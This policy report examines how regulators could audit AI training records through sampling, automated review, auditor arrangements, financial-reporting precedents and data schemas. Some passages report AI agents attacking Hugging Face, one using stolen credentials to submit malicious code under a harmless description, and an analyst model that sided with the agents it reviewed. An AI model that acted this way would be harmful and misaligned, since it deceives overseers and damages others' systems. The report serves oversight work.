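### How long it would take to read everything

The developer of the hypothetical trillion-weight model did 5,000 trial runs. Suppose a reviewer needs two hours for each run. Looking at 1,000 charts for one second each takes 17 minutes, and the reviewer spends the rest of the time reading the configuration and the engineers' notes and comparing the run with related ones.

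```
5,000 runs x 2 hours            = 10,000 hours
10,000 hours / 1,650 a year     = about 6 person-years
```

Six people could therefore read one developer's trial runs in a year if they did nothing else. Reading the runs of ten developers of this size would take 60 people, which is more than the AI Office's whole safety unit. That unit also has to test models, read risk reports and investigate incidents.

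AI agents could make the backlog much worse. Andrej Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days, and one person would take about ten months to review them at two hours each.

### What random sampling saves

A regulator that doesn't need to read everything can draw runs at random. Suppose some of the 5,000 runs have a problem that a reviewer would recognise, such as undeclared training data. If the reviewer reads *n* runs, each problem run has a chance of 1 - *n*/5,000 of staying out of the sample. The chance that all of them stay out is approximately:

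```
chance of missing every problem run = (1 - n / 5,000)^(number of problem runs)
```

With 10 problem runs and 1,294 reviews, the chance of missing all 10 is about 0.74^10, or 5%. So the reviewer has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Problem runs among 5,000 | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 29 | 58 |
| 50 | 290 | 580 |
| 10 | 1,294 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 9,500 |

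Sampling works very well for common problems. If a tenth of the runs are affected, one person can find an example in about a week and a half. The total number of runs hardly affects how many the reviewer must check. If 1% of runs have a problem, the reviewer needs to check about 300 to find one, whether the developer did 5,000 or 50,000.

Sampling saves much less when problems are rare. With 10 problem runs, it cuts the work from six person-years to about a year and a half, and with only one, it saves 5%. These figures are for finding at least one problem run. A sample of 1,294 runs would contain 2.6 of the 10 on average, so the regulator would have to keep looking to find the rest.

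The table also assumes that reviewers never overlook a problem. If they recognise only 70% of the problem runs they read, they need about 1,850 reviews instead of 1,294. If only one run has a problem, reading all 5,000 gives them only a 70% chance of catching it.

If a reviewer reads a sample of 290 runs out of 5,000 and finds no instance of a problem, the regulator can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the 5,000 have it. But 1% is 50 runs, and one of them could have produced the model that the public uses.

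### Choosing runs by risk

Rare problems call for selecting the runs most likely to have them. Suppose a set of warning signs picks out 500 of the 5,000 runs, and 5 of the 10 problem runs are among them. A 95% chance of finding at least one then takes 225 reviews instead of 1,294. Useful warning signs could include:

- **Importance.** The run is in the lineage of a model that the public or the developer's own staff use.
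- **Changes during the run.** Somebody altered the data, the architecture or the reward software after training began.
- **Figures that clash.** For example, the reported compute implies that the chips ran at an implausibly low speed.
- **Gaps.** Part of a metric series is missing, or a hash arrived long after the developer says it saved the checkpoint.
- **Incidents.** The finished model did something harmful, and inspectors can trace its lineage back to the relevant training.
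- **Tips.** The AI Office has a secure channel through which developers' staff can report possible violations.

Incidents seem the strongest of these because they show that something went wrong. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. A regulator could use such a log to decide which training records to request. The log would not help with problems that have not yet caused an incident.

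Warning signs can fail badly. Xia and colleagues, for example, missed almost all the skipped updates when they looked for unusual training steps. A developer that learned which signs the regulator used could also avoid triggering them. Regulators should therefore also review some runs chosen at random. In the example, reviewing 225 flagged runs and about 290 others would take one person just over 1,000 hours, or seven to eight months. The random reviews would also show whether the warning signs were missing something common.

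### Software that reads records

An ordinary script can do much of the first selection without AI. It can check that every run has a configuration file, that hashes match, that step numbers have no gaps, and that tokens per step multiplied by steps equals the reported total. It gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run. But it can't tell whether an engineer's note describes a harmless repair or an attempt to get around a safety rule, which a language model might be able to do.

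The best test of language models on compliance work used documents rather than logs. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. The systems had eight uses, such as credit scoring and exam supervision, and each excerpt addressed one of five articles of the AI Act, including the one on record-keeping. About two thirds of the excerpts were meant to describe violations. Three legal experts from a team of six scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply, and ten language models did the same.

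The researchers measured agreement with the median expert on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.863 and was within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. The weakest model, o3 mini, scored 0.624. It was more lenient than the median expert on 54.2% of the excerpts and harsher on only 1.7%. A regulator using a model this lenient would miss many violations. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but reduced its overall agreement with the experts.

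These results are encouraging but have limits. The experts agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.651 on a related scale, and gave one credit-scoring excerpt scores of 1, 5 and 5. The middle opinion that the models matched might therefore be wrong. The documents were synthetic and described high-risk systems instead of general-purpose models. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could write documentation to please an automated reader. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

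Checking whether a document is complete is easier and can be very cheap. Mamirov and colleagues built software that searches the web for a model's documentation. Three language models then label each of 23 topics as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. But the software measures only how much a developer wrote, so a document with a precise but false account of its training data could earn full marks.

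There is much less evidence on how well AI reads training records. One of the closest tests is of Anthropic's reward-hacking monitor, which caught about 90% of realistic examples, but it reads the model's attempts at tasks, not loss curves or configuration files. A regulator would need to measure AI's accuracy on those itself.

Here is what a good result would be worth. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90% of problem runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

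```
Problem runs flagged      10 x 90%       = 9
Good runs flagged         4,990 x 5%     = about 250
Runs for people to read                  = about 260
```

Reviewers would need about 520 hours to read the flagged runs and would find 9 of the 10 problems if they made no mistakes. Reading randomly sampled runs would take five times as long to give a 95% chance of finding at least one problem. The software therefore saves reviewers a lot of time, even though 96% of its alarms are false.

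The 90% detection rate is hard to verify. Staff could plant 50 altered records among the real ones and count how many the software flags. If it flagged 45, the true rate for that kind of alteration would probably be between 78% and 97%. Staff would learn little from this test about how well the software detects problems that nobody thought to plant.

### How three people read 1,300 transcripts

The largest published attempt at this kind of reading took place at OpenAI in summer 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company examining the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and reported their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The records came from a cybersecurity test, not from training runs, but the reading problem was the same. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long,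 and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up.

If the transcripts averaged only two million tokens each, they would total 2.6 billion tokens. A person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need almost 80 working years to read them once. So the investigators gave most of the work to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed layers of further agents. OpenAI eventually let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute and gave them free use of the model, worth about $400,000, which is more than three years' pay at the top of the AI Office's advertised range.

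People still had to check whether the records were complete. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI searched more broadly and provided 1,196, some of which were in the earlier set. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to the action that produced it. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. A regulator could check a developer's training records similarly, for example by drawing jobs at random from the cluster's log and asking for the matching run in the experiment tracker.

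The AI analysts made mistakes that took a while to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues tried to spot-check this work but had to accept much of it on trust. They expect some errors remain, and think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the ones they found.

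The record of a training run could be easier for software to read because it is mostly numbers in a known order. But engineers' notes and reinforcement learning transcripts would probably cause the same trouble, and those records best explain why something happened.

### Relying on the models under supervision

GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to report on the attack, had also taken part in it, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the action.

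Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that Sol had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. This matters for a regulator because asking several copies of one model to vote would not remove a bias they share, and the regulator would see only that the copies agreed.

Using another company's model reduces this risk but exposes the developer's trade secrets to a competitor's servers. A regulator could avoid both problems by running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own machines. The best open-weight models are somewhat weaker than the leading models. DeepSeek said in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind, according to Transformer. That gap seems acceptable for sorting records. Models from different developers may still share blind spots, however, if they learned from similar data.

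Human reviewers should make any decision that could lead to a fine. They should also read the logs of some runs that the software has cleared, because checking only flagged runs would reveal its false alarms but not the problems it misses.

### An agency, private auditors or experts inside companies

Governments could employ more reviewers, leave the work to auditing firms, or rely on experts who work inside AI companies. The first serious attempts to place outside experts in these companies came in late 2026.

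| | Larger agency | Private auditors | Experts inside companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Public money; low salaries, slow hiring | Potentially very high; no settled way to fund them | Donations or company money |
| Independence | Strongest, because the developer can't end the arrangement | Weaker if the developer pays, or is also a business partner | Depends on who pays and who can withdraw access |
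| Access | Whatever the law allows, on request | Whatever the contract allows | Potentially the best, including conversations with staff |

A larger agency looks cheap in comparison. Six reviewers at the top of the AI Office's pay range would cost $720,000 a year in salaries and could read the 5,000 trial runs in the example. It would be hard, though, to find six people with the right experience who would accept that pay.

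Private firms can pay more. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, about 18 times the AI Office's €46.5 million. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

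Anthropic has since given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. They have company equipment and a workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from their reports but can't veto publication. One reason for the access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators can examine compute and training information the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish, and then share their conclusions.

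In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that rules like those for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

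The criticism about staffing is hard to dispute. Six people work about 9,900 hours a year, just under what it would take to read one developer's trial runs in the example, and METR's team has much other work to do. The criticism about independence seems right about METR's legal position, but it understates METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic in public, as it did over the risk from models automating research. METR also has funding from sources other than developers. It said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and its standard policy is to take no payment from developers for assessments like the one at OpenAI. Still, Wijk and colleagues admit that while drafting their report they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. A regulator with a legal right to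 the records would have less reason to worry about this because it would not depend on an invitation.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers more of the training process. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI examining, among other things, whether training rewards models for undermining human control. Apollo may also disclose the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can judge what it could not check.

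NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme looks much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

Experts inside a company can follow training as it happens and ask an engineer what a strange log entry means on the day it appears, which neither an agency nor an ordinary auditor can easily do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does such work, but the argument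 seems sound.

Giving outside experts access also creates more places from which secrets can leak. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Keeping training records on the developer's own equipment, as Anthropic does, reduces this risk but makes reviewers more dependent on the developer.

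All three options compete for the same people, and this is their biggest constraint. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess leading models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. The people who learn most about training records by working inside the companies may also find it hardest to work for the regulator afterwards, because of the Commission's rules on independence.

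## What financial regulators learned from mass reporting

AI regulators have hardly any experience collecting detailed technical records from a whole industry, but two American financial regulators have been doing it for years. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) collects records of swaps, a type of financial contract, and started before it had settled what the records should look like. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees a database of orders to buy and sell shares and options. It planned for longer than the CFTC did, and brokers began reporting only in 2020, eight years after the SEC adopted its rule.

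### Swaps after the 2008 crisis

In a swap, two parties agree to exchange payments that depend on something uncertain. One company might pay a fixed interest rate on $10 million and receive the changing market rate. In a credit default swap, one party pays a regular fee and the other pays compensation if a borrower defaults. Before the 2008 crisis, firms arranged many swaps privately and on custom terms, so regulators could not add up how much a bank stood to lose.

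Scott O'Malia (2013), then a CFTC commissioner, traced the reforms to a September 2009 meeting of the G20 group of large economies, where one of the principles was that firms should report their swaps to central repositories. Congress put this into law in the Dodd-Frank Act, and the CFTC set out the details in *Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2012). One party to each swap reports it to a swap data repository, a company that stores the records and makes them available to regulators. Dealers began reporting on 31 December 2012.

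Less than three months later, O'Malia (2013) admitted in *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank* that the data was unusable. The CFTC had told firms what to report but not which format to use, so more than 70 dealers each sent data in their own internal format. The rules required over 1,000 fields for each swap, and many arrived empty. The CFTC received data on only thousands of swaps a day, yet none of its programs could load it without crashing.

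The volume was small by the standards of AI training. Even 10,000 swaps a day with 1,000 fields each would produce 10 million values, a thousandth of the measurements from the hypothetical run with a trillion weights. The CFTC's problems came mostly from inconsistent records and weak software.

Staff also told O'Malia that they could not find the "London Whale" in the files. This was the nickname of a JPMorgan trader whose credit default swaps lost the bank $6.2 billion, according to Finextra's *CFTC computers crashing under weight of new swaps data*. A month later, O'Malia (2013) explained in *Making the CFTC's Surveillance Work* that the trader had built the position, worth over $150 billion, before swap reporting began. At the time, the CFTC could see only the part that had gone through a clearing house, a company that stands between the two parties and guarantees payment. So staff probably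 meant that they still could not have spotted a position of that kind, although doing so was the new system's main purpose.

The problem remained after another year of reporting. In March 2014, O'Malia told a London conference in *Disruptive Data* (2014) that there were four repositories and no single database. Staff had to search each repository's website and scroll by hand through sometimes 200 or more columns for each swap. One repository estimated that it handled 60 million messages a week. The repositories checked incoming reports inconsistently, so acceptance was weak evidence of a report's quality. The CFTC needed two full-time economists to produce its weekly summary of the market.

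Two invented records show why staff could not simply add the files together:

```
US repository:        FEB plc              Acme 5-year CDS            10,000,000
European repository:  First Example Bank   credit protection, Acme    10
```

These could be one contract that the bank had to report on both sides of the Atlantic, with the second amount expressed in millions. They could also be two contracts, which would double the bank's exposure to Acme.

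### Ten years of repairs

The repair relied on three international identifiers, and each one removes a different doubt about the invented records.

| Identifier | What it identifies | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity identifier | A firm | Whether "FEB plc" and "First Example Bank" are the same company |
| Unique product identifier | A type of contract | Whether both records describe the same kind of protection |
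| Unique transaction identifier | One particular contract | Whether the bank has one contract or two |

Cleary Gottlieb's *CFTC Overhauls Swaps Reporting Rules* (2020) explains that a financial firm reporting a swap must make sure the other party has a legal entity identifier, either by having that party get one or by obtaining one for it. If neither is feasible, the firm reports the other party to the CFTC. The United States also had to replace its own transaction code with the international one.

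Agreeing on the remaining fields took longer. In August 2013 CFTC staff issued guidance on 30 fields for credit default swaps and planned three more phases of about 30 fields each. In March 2014 the agency asked the industry about 70 questions on what to change, according to Better Markets' *CFTC Begins Swaps-Data Overhaul in Effort to Boost Comprehension* (2014). Regulators from the main derivatives markets began working on common definitions in November 2014. They published guidance on transaction and product identifiers in 2017 and on the other important fields in April 2018.

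The CFTC's *Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2020) added this guidance to American rules, with a compliance date of 25 May 2022, more than ten years after the original rule and more than nine after the first reports.

Some of the gaps the CFTC filled were basic. Its reporting rules had used the words "swap" and "execution" without defining them, although its other regulations did define a swap. The CFTC also proposed to record the date of each swap in Eastern Time, but dropped Eastern Time after several firms objected that their systems used coordinated universal time (UTC), the international standard. A swap agreed in New York at 8 p.m. on 3 March happens at 1 a.m. on 4 March in UTC, so a field called "execution date" could correctly contain either day.

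The new rules also require repositories to validate reports. A companion rule, the CFTC's *Certain Swap Data Repository and Data Reporting Requirements* (2020), changed repositories' earlier duty to confirm the data with both parties and required the reporting party to verify it.

Europe went through a similar process. Reporting began there in February 2014, and both parties to a contract generally reported it, so repositories could compare the two reports. The EU's rewrite, which took effect in April 2024, improved the definitions but increased the number of fields from 129 to 203.

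### The flash crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the CFTC took nearly five months to publish their joint account of this "flash crash". Forvis Mazars' *Broker-Dealer SEC Regulatory Update* (2024) traces the Consolidated Audit Trail to that event. The trail is a single record of orders across all American stock and options markets.

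The records available in 2010 were scattered. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how brokers once answered the regulator's questions on blue paper forms. An electronic version of these "blue sheets" is still in use, but it covers only completed trades. Separate audit trails covered Nasdaq shares and options. Combining the sources was slow, error-prone and sometimes impossible, because two sources might have no common field for matching records.

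The audit trail solves this with a chain of identifiers. In an invented example:

```
First broker      receives order A1, sends it on as B7
Second broker     receives B7, sends it to an exchange as C3
Exchange          receives C3 and executes it
Audit trail       A1 -> B7 -> C3 = one order
```

Each firm can keep its own order numbers as long as it records the number it received and the number it passed on. A central processor then links the events and gives the whole order one identifier.

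The trail includes orders that traders changed or cancelled, which the blue sheets omit. These orders matter because in spoofing, a kind of manipulation, a trader places orders only to move the price and then cancels them. A rule on AI training that covered only the runs behind released models would similarly omit runs that did not lead to a release.

The SEC proposed the audit trail 20 days after the crash, but building it took 14 years. The agency adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' detailed plan in 2016. It let brokers phase in their reporting in five steps from 2020. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, retired the older Nasdaq trail in September 2021 after confirming that the new data was accurate and reliable enough. The exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024.

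### Volume, cost and privacy

The 2016 plan for the audit trail projected more than 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the audit trail took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day, over ten times the forecast. Much of the growth came from options, where the median number of quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

Costs grew too, though more slowly than the data. The SEC had estimated $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' initial budget for 2025 was $248 million. The budget for 2026 is $156 million. In March 2026, after the exchanges had set that budget, the SEC approved changes to cut costs further, such as keeping data for less time and limiting little-used functions, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026* reports that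 the system's operating company, which proposed the changes in December 2025, expected them to save about $55 million to $73 million a year.

Arguments over who should pay made matters worse. The exchanges and FINRA ran the system, and FINRA complained that four groups of exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers had no vote but were supposed to bear much of the cost. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding model, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Under the replacement, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and the exchange or FINRA each pay a third. Brokers can't be billed under it after March 2028.

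The original plan also put investors' personal details in the central database. The SEC gave up on collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers in 2020, and American investors' names, addresses and birth years in February 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the details they already held. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades across several brokers because the system gives each customer a code, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name.

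On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail and pay for it with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, welcomed the plan and said the system had long been "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". SIFMA, another trade group, had already called for the change in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, citing privacy risks, poor governance and cost overruns.

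Randall says the plan would remove more than $100 million in annual costs. That is almost two thirds of the 2026 budget, and firms would still report substantially the same data, so the figure probably includes earlier cuts. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), firms would also have to synchronise most of the clocks that timestamp their trading records to within 50 milliseconds of federal time and keep the synchronisation logs for at least three years. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

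### What carries over to training records

The CFTC's and SEC's reporting systems both took more than a decade to reach their intended form. For much of that time, the CFTC had data it could not use and the SEC was still waiting for data. An AI regulator could partly avoid both problems by starting with a few well-defined fields.

Regulators should establish identifiers before collecting bulk data, because working out afterwards which records belong together is slow and sometimes impossible. Identifiers also reveal little; the audit trail's customer codes, for example, let regulators connect trades without storing names. Codes for models, data sets and training runs could connect records from several organisations in much the same way.

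Regulators should define terms before they standardize file formats. The lack of a common format, which O'Malia blamed, was part of the problem, but putting all 70 dealers on one format would not have settled which time zone determined the date. The same problem arises with the batch size of 16, which could mean several different things.

Regulators should check records as they arrive, using the same tests for everyone. An engineer can easily supply a missing unit the day after a run ends but may not remember it two years later.

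The budget has to cover analysis as well as collection. The audit trail's 2025 budget works out to about $1.60 per million events received in 2024. The invented developer's final run and 5,000 trial runs produced 110 billion measurements, less than a fifth of what the audit trail receives on an average trading day. Handling them at the same rate would cost about $180,000. The six reviewers needed to read the trial runs would cost four times as much, even at the AI Office's salaries. An AI regulator would therefore probably spend more on people than on storing measurements, though the comparison is rough because linking orders is different work from storing loss curves.

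Regulators also need money to secure the data they collect. O'Malia warned in 2013 that the CFTC's safeguards were inadequate for the trading algorithms and strategies it had begun to hold. Training records contain fewer personal details than the original audit trail did, but a central store of several developers' methods would be just as attractive to thieves.

### Where the comparison fails

Financial regulators have a stronger reason than AI regulators to collect everything. A bank's danger to the financial system depends on its total position, which a regulator can see only by combining reports from many places. A training record can be useful by itself. For example, an inspector could have found Anthropic's reward error without seeing another developer's records. Comparing developers would help a regulator judge what is normal, but doesn't require records of every run from every company.

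There are also fewer developers than traders. The Commission's first requests under the AI Act went to just over 30 companies, while the CFTC had to handle more than 70 dealers as well as other types of firm. A small team could learn how each leading AI developer keeps its records and translate the important fields itself, at least until common definitions were ready.

Trades are more uniform than training runs. A share order has a buyer or seller, a price, a quantity and a time. Swaps are less uniform. In a statement that the CFTC published with its 2020 rules, a commissioner called them "highly variable" and difficult to put into standard formats. But even an unusual swap is an agreement with identifiable parties and terms. Training runs can branch and merge, so it isn't always clear what one record should cover.

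Training methods also change faster than financial contracts. The international guidance on swap fields took about three and a half years to write, long enough for advice on measuring compute, such as that from Erben and colleagues, to go out of date. If AI regulators took as long as the CFTC did, their definitions could describe methods that developers no longer used.

The most important difference is that a trade has two parties, while a training run has no second party keeping a matching record. If one bank reports a $10 million swap and the other reports the same swap as $1 million, at least one report is wrong, and a regulator can find the conflict without knowing anything else about the deal.

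A cloud company may have a partial record of a training run that regulators can check against the developer's report. Suppose a developer reports using 10,000 rented chips for 60 days, but the cloud company billed it for 20,000 over the same period. The developer would have to explain the other 600,000 chip-days, which might have gone to trial runs, serving customers or training an undeclared model. The bill would not show which data the developer used or what its software rewarded, and a developer that owns its data centres would have no such bill.

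## How a standard reporting format could work

A regulator that wants software to compare reports from many developers needs a schema, which is a fixed list of fields with their meanings, units and permitted values. No regulator has one for training runs, but existing formats contain much of what it would need. Most of the remaining work is agreeing on definitions.

### What developers publish now

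The European Commission issues its Model Documentation Form as a Word file, so an official comparing 30 models would have to open 30 documents and copy out the answers. The Commission could probably issue the same form as a structured data file without a new law.

The EU standardised the questions in its public summaries of training data but not the file format, so developers have published them in different forms. *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* found summaries for 11 models from seven developers before enforcement began in August 2026. Google, Meta and OpenAI published PDFs, while Microsoft used a plain-text "data summary card". Hugging Face put its summary for SmolLM3 in an interactive web page, and Maynard, the paper's author, had to extract the answers from the page's source code. No register lists the summaries, so Maynard traced several of them through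 an academic survey and model descriptions on Hugging Face.

Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had described their data in ordinary prose instead of using the template. Maynard attributes most such gaps to the later deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025. That deadline can't explain why Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a newer model, has no summary.

The template's answers are also too coarse. Developers report the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. SmolLM3 has only 3 billion weights, but it falls in the top band along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The middle band is so wide that one model in it could have trained on 10,000 times as much text as another. Every developer ticked the box for publicly available data sets, so that answer does not distinguish them. The box for user data is more useful, because OpenAI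 and Meta ticked it and the open developers did not.

The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that gave feedback on three drafts of the EU's transparency rules, has asked for machine-readable documentation so that regulators can collect and compare it easily. It also criticises the open text boxes in the EU's form, which let developers answer in very little detail, and recommends specific criteria and predefined categories. Without that second change, vague answers would still be hard to compare, even in a machine-readable file.

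### Formats that already exist

| Format | What it describes well | What a regulator would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment trackers' own formats | Settings and metric series | Shared names and units |
| W3C PROV | Which things came from which | A vocabulary for training |
| Croissant | The contents of a data set | How a run used the data |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | The components of a model or program | What happened during the run |
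| ISO/IEC and European logging standards | Events in AI systems | Specific fields for training runs |

Exports from experiment trackers are a convenient starting point for a standard format because they are already machine-readable. But engineers choose most of the field names themselves, and they can record a batch size without its unit.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, published PROV in 2013 as a general way to record where things came from. It distinguishes entities, such as checkpoints and data sets, from the activities that use or produce them and the agents responsible. The middle of the Olmo 3 lineage would look roughly like this:

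```
mid-training A    used            pre-trained model
mid-training B    used            pre-trained model
model A           generated by    mid-training A
model B           generated by    mid-training B
merged model      derived from    model A, model B
```

PROV handles merging well, unlike a simple list of runs. But it isn't specific to AI training, so someone still has to define "mid-training" and decide whether a teacher model counts as something a run used.

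Croissant, a format from MLCommons, does a similar job for data sets. It describes the files in a data set and how their records are structured. The ODI, which helps maintain Croissant, recommends it for the data behind general-purpose models. An inspector could not learn from a Croissant file that a training run read one file four times and never reached another.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components so that users can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces official support for including AI to 2023, when the American cybersecurity agency CISA argued that AI models are software and that SBOMs should cover them and their data.

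In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines on the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. The guidelines arrange the information in seven groups, including models, data sets and infrastructure. The fields for a model include its producers, a hash of its weights, and its training properties. A model's lineage includes models used for distillation, so it is broader than the dependencies field in the EU's form.

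Two of the G7 fields show how hard it is to write good definitions. Lineage is one item in a general description of the model, alongside its capabilities and limitations, so developers could write it as a paragraph that software can't use to trace one model to the next. The model's timestamp is the date of its latest update, but developers may also use the field for the release date, so two developers could fill it in correctly with dates that mean different things.

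Most bills of materials also depend on the developer's honesty. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that avoids this by having a separate platform, instead of the developer, train the model and write the record. The developer uploads the data, the starting model and the settings. The platform runs the training, records the software environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a bill of materials in the CycloneDX format.

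Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds regardless of training time, which was 3% of the shortest run (13 seconds) and less than 0.2% of the longest (231 seconds). These were small jobs on a single gaming GPU, and larger files take longer to hash. At 1 GB per second, hashing one 14 TB checkpoint from the hypothetical trillion-weight run would take nearly four hours, although many machines could share the work.

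The platform's main drawback is that it accepts no code from the developer. It offers only a few approved procedures for models that learn from tables or images, and no leading developer could work within these limits. It also can't detect poisoned data in a valid file, and it does not yet link one bill of materials to the next to show a model's lineage.

*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) takes a less automated approach, with separate templates for data sets, models and applications. The templates refer to each other to avoid repetition, and each version of a document is treated as a permanent record. The model template covers architecture, hyperparameters, training time and compute. Of 15 potential users interviewed, eight raised duplicated information as a problem and seven feared that the amount of detail would overwhelm people with narrower jobs. In practice, developers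 would mostly log information that software generated while they worked.

The two draft standards on AI logging are less relevant to training runs than they sound. Smith reports in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June. The European one, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and the European standards body CEN plans to publish it in May 2027, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*. The European draft covers a system's whole life cycle in principle, but its stated purposes for logging concern risks, monitoring after release and the system's operation. Its examples of events include sensor readings and changes in accuracy. A company could log such events thoroughly without recording how it trained the model.

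A finished standard may be more helpful for definitions. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) sets out what information people may need about an AI system and what each item means. A schema for training runs could reuse some of that standard's vocabulary.

Mamirov and colleagues advise against adding an entirely new framework to the many that already exist. They propose 20 to 30 core fields on top of existing documents, published as JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. Their examples, such as intended use, benchmarks and known risks, mostly describe the finished model. A regulator interested in training would need different fields but could follow the same approach.

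### One possible design

The design below is an illustration, and no regulator has proposed it. The developer would keep most of the information and send the regulator only enough to know what to ask for.

| Part | Contents | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model filing | About a page: the developer, the release date, the last training run, total compute and a contact | The regulator, with most of it public |
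| Run register | One row for each large run, released or not | The regulator, in confidence |
| Raw records | Configuration, metric series, data order, code version, engineers' notes and some checkpoints | The developer, who sends hashes during the run and files on request |

Only developers with a model trained using more than 10^25 operations would have to report to the register. Others would send just the model filing. Reporting developers would add a row for each run that used more than 10^23 operations, the figure the EU uses to identify general-purpose models. On chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, a run of that size would take about 69,000 chip-hours and cost about $139,000 at $2 an hour. A developer spending $5 billion on such runs could do at most about 36,000. At 2 kilobytes per row, that developer's register would take up at most about 72 megabytes.

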